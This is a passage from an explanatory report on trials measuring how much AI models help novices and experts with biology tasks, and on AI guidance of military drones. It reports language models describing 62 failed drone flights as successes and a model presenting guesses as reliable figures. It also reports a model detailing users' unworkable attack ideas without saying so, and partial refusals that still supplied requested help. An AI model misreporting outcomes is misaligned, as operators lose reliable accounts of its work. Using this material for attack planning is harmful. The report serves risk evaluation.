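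SecureBio also has a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess, in which test-takers write their answers instead of choosing from statements. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on this test and beat every human expert on it and three others. These comparisons are rough because experts often answer only some of the questions. For example, the one expert who had outscored the earlier GPT-5.5 on the specialist-knowledge test had answered just two questions.

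These results are strong evidence that models can write better answers to practical virology questions than most virologists can without AI. The results don't show whether an untrained person could use those answers, which Zhang and colleagues tried to find out with human volunteers.

### Novices with and without AI

Zhang and colleagues gave eight sets of biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through questions for two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, to work with or without AI, usually on a single long task. Participants with AI could consult several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini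 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a virology question to 13 hours for the longest task.

With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, though they still got most answers wrong. The headline figure of "4.16 times as accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer with and without AI, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

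On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI, about what they might have got by guessing, and 27.7% with it. On the test about human pathogens, their score rose from 10.4% without AI to 41.3% with it. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On the fourth, a test of general molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

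The comparison favors the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each question on these laboratory tests, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. Extra time cannot explain the whole difference, because novices without AI had just as long and did very badly. But the experts might have kept their lead with more time.

AI made no clear difference on the longest task, a virology design exercise. Novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The researchers gave everyone the published paper the exercise was based on, so participants had to interpret it but didn't have to find it. AI may therefore help novices less when they already have the right source, though one task with 15 participants is weak evidence. A mistake in the instructions also left out part of what graders would normally mark.

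### Why the AI often did better alone

On most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than the novices using AI, so some novices must have had a correct answer available and not used it. The model scored 49.2% on molecular biology, compared with the novices' 25.3%, and 60.5% on a broader set of laboratory questions, compared with their 42.2%.

About 83% of participants tried to check what the AI told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. But a novice has little basis for choosing between two confident explanations. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better.

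A novice who had copied the best model's answers would often have outscored those who tried to think for themselves. The uplift measured in a trial therefore depends on how people use AI as well as on what the model knows, so a trial can understate how much AI could help someone who uses it better. Uplift could grow as people learn to use AI, even if the models learn no more biology. The result also means that a person adds little to some kinds of paperwork, which an agent could do alone.

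Deferring to the AI is a good strategy on a test with an answer key, where the only penalty for a wrong answer is a lost mark. In a real project, a wrong answer can waste weeks and scarce materials, and the novice may not know which step went wrong. Participants were overconfident even with AI. Those with AI who reported complete confidence averaged only about 45%, compared with 35% for equally confident participants without it.

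On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation may help more on open-ended questions. But participants could also use a research tool that searched the internet. A few found some of the exam's questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers to the exam early.

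Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting around the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure comes from software that searched participants' written comments for signs of difficulty. The same software recorded refusals by an AI for 25% of participants while they were using AI and for 22% while they weren't, so it was evidently counting something other than refusals.

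### Planning trials from 2024 to 2026

To cause harm, a person would need a workable plan as well as correct answers. The earliest trials found little evidence that AI helped with planning. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND compared attack plans that experts, students and novices wrote with and without AI. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than those written without AI, and plans written with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

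OpenAI ran a larger trial the same year with 50 people who had doctorates in biology and 50 students. Some worked with GPT-4 and others with only the internet. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but again the gains were not statistically significant. The models in both trials are far less capable than those of 2026, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's trial did raise the possibility, which later trials support, that AI gives more help with planning to people who already know the subject.

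Anthropic's trials in 2025 were the first to find a clearer effect. In the trial of Claude Opus 4, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had a version of the model without safeguards, others had only the internet, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Zhang and colleagues describe the gains in Anthropic's early trials as notable, but in an earlier trial with novices, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Later in 2025, Anthropic found that people with doctorates did nearly twice as well on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

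Anthropic published two more trials of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In one, PhD biologists with no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult virology task that other scientists had already published. Those with the model averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, though only 12 people used the model and six did not.

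A procedure could score high and still not work. The graders also checked 18 points where a mistake would certainly ruin the procedure, and counted mistakes there as critical failures.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
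| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Even the best procedure written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the model's help notable if the average had fallen below 1.8. With an average of 4.3 failures out of 18, the biologists got 76% of the points right. If the points were equally hard and independent, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.76¹⁸, or about 0.7%. With 1.8 failures, it would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. Someone could revise a procedure after it failed, but they would need laboratory time and enough skill to find the mistake.

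The table also shows how uncertain the results of such small trials are. Biologists made more critical errors with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. That may be due to chance, or to the group with the older model being able to spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview alone did about as well as biologists using it. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the people seem to have added little in this test on paper, even though these were trained biologists.

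In Anthropic's other trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help. The graders did not consider any plan both highly improved by the AI and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without saying that it would not work. Established experts who worked with the model usually produced plans that they themselves considered largely feasible. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show how much the model contributed to anyone's plan.

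### Trials with later models

In June 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos 5 with teams instead of individuals. Each of the five teams had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but less on acquisition and production, which depend most on the physical world. Experts found critical gaps in all five plans.

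In a harmless exercise with the same model, six two-person teams, each with a biologist and an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. The biologists on three teams were specialists in plant disease, and those on the other three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams scored higher than all three specialist teams. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

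Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but there were only six teams. If specialists and generalists were equally good at the task, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. All six teams also had AI, so we can't tell how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The figure of 72.5 days is a judgement rather than a measurement.

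Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model.

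In a separate test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked its own science fellows to plan the development of a harmful agent with the model's help. Graders rated their plans marginally feasible, with significant gaps. The fellows needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers. Reviewers also found that the model presented guesses as reliable figures and often settled on the same design however people phrased the request. Asking many copies of the model for a plan may therefore produce fewer different ideas than there are copies.

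The trials suggest that AI helps novices more with answering questions than with planning. Novices gain a great deal on separate questions with known answers, because they can pass on what the model tells them. A plan has to be right at many points, and users who don't know the subject tend to carry the model's errors into it. AI may therefore increase the danger from fairly skilled people the most, at least until models get better at finding their own mistakes.

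### What developers' tests measure

Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, reviewed the biological tests of eight developers and concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models had already reached very high scores on most of the public ones. A model that fails easy questions is unlikely to help with hard ones, but a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out much of what makes the real task difficult.

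Some high scores may not reflect biological understanding. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model may do well because similar questions appeared in its training data, and that simple statistical patterns are enough to solve some tests involving genetic sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test is less open to these objections than most, since its questions are original and concern practical problems. Experts who took it averaged only 22.1%, so it could still measure models' progress long after they had passed human scores on easier tests.

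Developers also seldom publish the questions or scoring rules for their own trials, which makes the results hard to interpret. Ho and Berg give the example of the planning trial for Claude Opus 4, in which people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic said it would see significant additional risk if AI multiplied that score by five. That would be 125%, so no model could have reached the threshold if the maximum score was 100%, but Anthropic had not published the maximum.

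Developers can reply that a detailed scoring guide would tell an attacker which steps matter most. Ho and Berg partly agree, but note that publishing a detail such as the maximum score would help nobody build a weapon. Outside testing is a partial solution, because a trusted organisation can see the questions and publish only the results. *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* sets out SecureBio's rules for independent work. SecureBio chose its own methods for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, but still depended on OpenAI for access to the model.

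Not every developer's results receive this kind of check. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) criticises Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of that model's chemical and biological abilities before release. It also objects that Anthropic relied on the subjective ratings of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten in some exercises. The review still agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the model. Anthropic also has doubts about some of its tests, and plans to drop one on evading DNA suppliers' safety checks because the automatic scoring may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not.

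Refusals distort results in another way. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers eight of the other ten correctly. If researchers count refusals as failures, the model scores 8%. If they leave refusals out, it scores 80%. Its true ability could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, depending on how many of the 90 refused questions it could have answered. In a similar real case, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens and did very well on the rest.

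Testers try to avoid refusals by using versions of a model with fewer safeguards, but Anthropic's versions without safeguards still occasionally refused or underperformed. xAI reports that its model Grok 4.6 checks the test environment for clues about the user's intent and refuses if it finds something suspicious. Refusals can also be partial. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 would decline a task, propose a safer alternative and then supply much of what the original task required. Counting those runs as failures would understate how much help a user received.

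The most basic objection to these tests is that none involves laboratory work. They cannot measure manual skill, and they provide little evidence about whether a group could obtain a suitable laboratory without attracting attention. The tests also often replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones, such as protecting a crop. This is less serious and easier to defend, since many of the skills are the same and no responsible tester would ask volunteers to develop a real weapon.

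Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate both obstacles, because expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other difficulties and many people already have access to laboratories. The tests also cover a good part of the work that comes before any experiment, so they conclude that Anthropic was right to add safeguards to Opus 4 even though the evidence was inconclusive. They think answering the sceptics would probably require trials in which people do the laboratory work.

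## Trials in a real laboratory

Researchers have begun to test whether a lack of practical skill would stop an amateur. They put beginners in a laboratory, give some of them AI and check what they produce. In the largest trial, access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many beginners finished the work. A later analysis suggests that this was partly because the models gave bad advice, and newer models may give better advice.

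### The argument from tacit knowledge

A written procedure leaves out much of what its author knows. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, gives the example of a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work alongside them, and adapting the procedure to the new site took three more years of experiments.

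Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, describes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to one person, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team splits up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. An AI system that offers laboratory tips supplies only what people can put into words, and a beginner can't tell whether the tips are right. The Soviet case is good evidence about industrial production but weaker evidence about a small group that needs only a small amount, because part of the factory's trouble came from moving a large process to a new place.

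Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection. As evidence that such skills are within reach, they cite the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter the iGEM biological engineering contest each year. But those students can usually ask a teacher for help, unlike someone working in secret.

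Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that most of what a person needs for a difficult technical project can be put into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. They also report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus, but that evidence comes from conversations with the models, not from beginners who followed the advice in a laboratory.

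Both sides accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire. They disagree about whether an attacker would need it and how far a beginner could get without a teacher. A trial can test the second question directly.

### 153 beginners and five tasks

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in all.

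The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end of the trial. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

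The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and operate unfamiliar equipment. They could try as often as they liked.

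The scientists who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them, so their expectations about AI couldn't affect the scores. Hong and colleagues also registered their main measure, completion of the core sequence, before the trial began, which kept them from choosing a more striking one afterwards. The table shows the share of each group that succeeded, counting people who dropped out as failures.

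| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. The *P*-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

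AI helped most clearly with growing cells. The difference between the groups just missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059), but among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, which was significant (*P* = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. This evidence is suggestive but not firm, because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, and four independent tests have nearly a one in five chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

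They also divided these four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the final completion of the DNA task. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate leads would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. In a statistical model designed for ordered steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. AI probably helped more beginners get started and get further, but it did not help more of them finish the core sequence in eight weeks.

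### What nine completions can show

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, many more than did. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. So few people in either group succeeded that two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%.

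A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, this trial's power would have been only 36%. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, its power would have been 73%. The main result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. They devised this analysis after the planned one, so it deserves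 less weight, although other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates.

Active Site concludes with some confidence that AI did not have a large effect. That is fair if "large" means a fivefold increase. But the forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, a 2.25-fold increase, which still lies inside the interval. They clearly overestimated how many beginners would finish with AI, but it is not nearly as clear from the trial that they overestimated the ratio between the two rates.

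The results without AI are also relevant to the dispute about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that basic skills are easy to pick up. But more than nine in ten people in each group failed to complete the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory.

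The few who finished may have been unusually able. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual rates for the whole sequence were two to three times higher, so the same people probably tended to succeed at each task. The average is therefore a poor guide to what the most capable beginners can do, and they are the ones an analyst of terrorism would worry about.

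### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience took part. All of them used the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1. They had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein and could try twice.

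On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference and the four successes fell at random among the ten people, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur about 26% of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on the second attempt, which makes four with AI and two without, although the paper reports three without AI.

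Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the results probably overstate what either group could have done alone. The researchers' observations are more useful than the numbers. While planning the trial, they tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

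Romero-Severson and colleagues think future trials should focus on how AI helps people rather than on statistical significance. That makes sense for a pilot, and knowing how AI helps could show where a safeguard would do the most good. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know roughly how large the effect is, and a trial with ten people is too small to estimate that.

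### Why AI helped more on paper

In Zhang and colleagues' paper-based study, AI made beginners about 3.5 times as accurate. The estimate for laboratory tasks is 1.42 times. The two studies used much the same models, so model quality can't explain the difference. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may add far more to digital analysis than to physical work. That is probably right, but the need for manual skill is only one of several possible reasons for the gap, and some of the others could disappear as models improve.

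Beginners may ask poor questions because, at a laboratory bench, they must first notice that something is wrong and then explain it. In a written test, an expert has already described the problem precisely. Participants in the Active Site trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. Using AI more might not have helped. Those who used it most were not significantly more successful at growing cells, though people who were struggling may also have asked more questions.

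Text is also a poor way to teach movement. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video can show techniques that are hard to describe. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Wrong advice also held participants back. On the DNA task, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 of those 60 had a plan in their last attempt that could have worked. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND found this by going back to participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original figures had suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle, because 56 of the 60 appeared to have requested the right materials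 but only 12 people completed the task. Many had requested wrong materials as well, and then used those.

Twelve of the 29 people succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the rate based on the original count. Roughly half of those who requested materials were therefore bound to fail, however good their lab skills, because of a choice they could have made entirely on a computer. The models had often given them incorrect advice about this choice, which helps explain why the AI group did no better on this task than people using only the internet.

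If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan despite bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed, so practical skill remained a serious obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They think a new trial might find greater uplift.

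AISI had already reached a more worrying conclusion in its trends report. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. Internal studies also indicated that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Active Site trial. Writing a feasible procedure is mostly desk work, even if somebody checks it in a laboratory, and novices' success with AI doesn't by itself show that AI improved their performance.

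### Newer models and longer projects

No laboratory trial of similar size appears to have tested the models of 2026. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials, but its report on Beam, its open-weight model, includes only a small planning exercise. Beginners wrote plans with either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3, and the company concluded that neither offered material uplift. The evidence doesn't support so firm a conclusion, because the sample was too small for statistical significance and comparing two models can't show whether either helps more than the internet alone.

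Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's authors, notes in a post for METR (2026) that four leading models came out while the trial was running. Preparing the trial took four people more than a year. He considers the shortage of people able to run such a study a bigger obstacle than the $1.9 million cost. He proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide. This would work best for models that a company can restrict later, because nobody can recall an open-weight model if a trial finds a problem six months after its release.

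The Active Site trial was also easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, chose a virus that is simpler to make than influenza and did not ask anyone to combine the results into one continuous project. A real attacker would have none of these advantages and would also have to avoid attention. But participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue beyond eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker might spend years. No one has measured which set of differences matters more.

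### Biologists, teams and automated laboratories

Neither trial tested whether AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory. If AI helps skilled people most, as the planning trials suggested, a trial limited to beginners would reveal the danger only after AI was already helping biologists. But beginners far outnumber biologists, so even a small benefit to beginners could matter if many of them wanted to cause harm.

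Some evidence from legitimate research suggests that the benefit to professionals could be large. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient when a professional laboratory carried them out. The study had no comparison group of biologists working without AI, and improving one procedure does not show how much faster a whole project would go. It does show that a model's suggestions can be valuable when skilled people test them. GPT-5 was also one of the models available to Active Site's beginners near the end of their trial.

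Another gap is that participants in the Active Site trial worked alone, while in a real group one person could use the AI and another could do the experiments. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established task, and experiments closer to dangerous work need stricter oversight. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add that a team takes time to build shared knowledge, particularly if secrecy limits what its members can tell one another.

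An attacker might try to avoid needing manual skill by using a laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments on Ginkgo Bioworks' automated platform. But experts told NTI that such laboratories can mostly automate only particular kinds of work and can't switch easily between tasks. A long project in which each stage needs its own equipment and skills is very different from running one kind of experiment thousands of times.

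Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a more flexible system called AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks such laboratories could reduce the skill their users need, making both useful research and risky work easier. If these laboratories could do most laboratory work, an AI agent would need much less physical help from people. AutoDNA is still far from that. People built it, prepared its materials, kept it supplied and dealt with some equipment failures, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. The scientists did not test whether beginners could use it to do work they could not do by hand.

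## Drones in war and tests of AI control of machines

AI agents run very few laboratories, but AI already helps steer attack drones in the war in Ukraine. The steering software is far simpler than the agents in the hacking tests. People often blur this difference when they talk about "AI drones", but a program's ability to follow a moving vehicle is not evidence that an AI could plan an attack.

### Guidance, coordination and command

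Guidance software steers a single drone. It may hold the route when satellite signals fail, or follow an object that a person has marked on a screen. Coordination software lets a group of drones share what they detect and divide the work among themselves. People usually call such a group a swarm. A general AI agent would do a commander's job. It would take an instruction in ordinary language, plan the mission, send out the machines and change the plan as reports came in.

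Russian and Ukrainian forces have both deployed drones that lock onto targets with cameras and computer vision, according to a November 2025 Reuters report cited by Lee. Coordination between drones is at an earlier stage. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research organisation, found only small-scale experiments. She has since concluded that Russia is well on its way to having drone swarms, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms*. In publicly known cases, general-purpose AI agents have commanded drones only in tests.

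People also use general models to write software for weapons. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said models from a year earlier would not have been as good at improving a drone or a missile's software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Russian freelancers who used Claude for a drone swarm got as far as loading their software onto real hardware for simulations, Lee reports. The Next Web counts six weapons cases in Anthropic's report, with three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

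### How much of the flight is automated

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024. That year its forces began buying 10,000 with AI enhancements, or about one for every 200 built. The most common Ukrainian-made type was the first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using video from its camera. On AI-guided versions, software can take over for the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Losing the pilot's link to jamming, or deliberate radio interference, then matters less.

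CSIS reported that software could recognise a target from about 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Harsh weather, camouflage and fast-moving targets still made recognition difficult. People still decided whether to attack. In December 2024, Ukraine fought a battle near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. Bondar said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield.

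The evidence from 2026 is less clear. In September, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) reported that AI helped drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but could not fully replace the operator. In October, a Radio Svoboda headline, Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), quoted the claim that a drone could now find and hit a target with no operator. In The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, Bondar discusses her conclusion that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. These accounts can all be true, since a few systems may be able to finish an attack alone while most cannot. They are hard to check because footage of a strike doesn't show whether a person approved the target.

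By August 2026, Ukraine was sending more than 300 long-range drones a day against targets in Russia, and President Zelensky wanted 1,000, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that ground robots carried out more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions in 2026. It is unclear from these figures how many of the machines used AI.

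### Hit rates and how far to trust them

The best-known estimate of what guidance software adds, from Bondar's study, puts the success rate of drone strikes at 10–20% without autonomous navigation and 70–80% with it. If each drone has an independent chance *p* of success, an army needs an average of 1 ÷ *p* drones per success, which is five to ten without the software and 1.3 to 1.4 with it. This roughly matches Bondar's own figures of eight or nine drones per target without the software and one or two with it.

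The study describes a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges allow for anything from a 3.5-fold rise (from 20% to 70%) to an eightfold one (from 10% to 80%). Success could also mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Bondar relied on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, and manufacturers have a financial interest in favorable results. The comparison was also uncontrolled, since an army may give its scarce AI-guided drones to its best crews or send them against easier targets. It is therefore safer to conclude that guidance software helps a good deal than to rely on any particular multiple.

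Hit rates also go out of date as each side adapts. Maksym Savanevskyi explains in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо. Куди йде автономність дронів* (2026) why jamming may be losing its effect on AI-guided drones and what defenders can achieve with dummy targets. Bondar thought software could identify decoys that fool the human eye, but only if its developers kept retraining it on new data from the front.

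Claims about air defence need the same caution. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that its forces were shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones in September 2026. Zelensky also cited internal Russian documents showing plans to spend $12 billion on such drones and similar weapons in 2027. Both figures come from Ukraine's government, which has an interest in publicising them because the first could reassure its public that the defences work and the second could persuade its allies that the threat is growing.

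### General models as pilots

How well a general model flies a drone depends heavily on which tasks it has to do itself. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, connected language models to two widely used autopilot programs. The model gave orders such as "take off" or "fly to this point", and the autopilot kept the aircraft stable. In simulation, eight of 11 models completed at least 90% of six kinds of routine mission with one autopilot, and seven did so with the other. These rates somewhat overstate the models' performance because the researchers repeated some failed flights after fixing faults in their own software.

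The models were bad at timing. When told to hold position for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of the target in only 26 of 110 trials. When the researchers counted hold time as part of the mission, only one model reached 90% with the first autopilot, and three did with the second. On a survey flight lasting more than ten minutes, three of nine attempts succeeded, and only one had done so before the researchers raised their limits on cost and the number of steps.

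The models also gave unreliable reports. Of 1,037 flights, 124 failed, and the models described 62 of the failures as successes. In 28 of those cases, the researchers traced the false claim to a wrong or ambiguous message from their own software, so better software would prevent some of these errors. On real aircraft, 25 of 27 scored flights succeeded, but these took place in netted cages at no more than 2 metres a second, with a safety pilot holding a switch that could stop the motors.

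Results were much worse when models had to find their way by camera. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on simulated missions such as reading a number plate, inspecting a fire or following a road. None had special training for aircraft. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 34.8% of the time, compared with 84.4% for people, although only five people took part. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best in Air and colleagues' test of self-replication, succeeded 3.3% of the time. Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B reached 26.7%, so the leading closed models had no great advantage.

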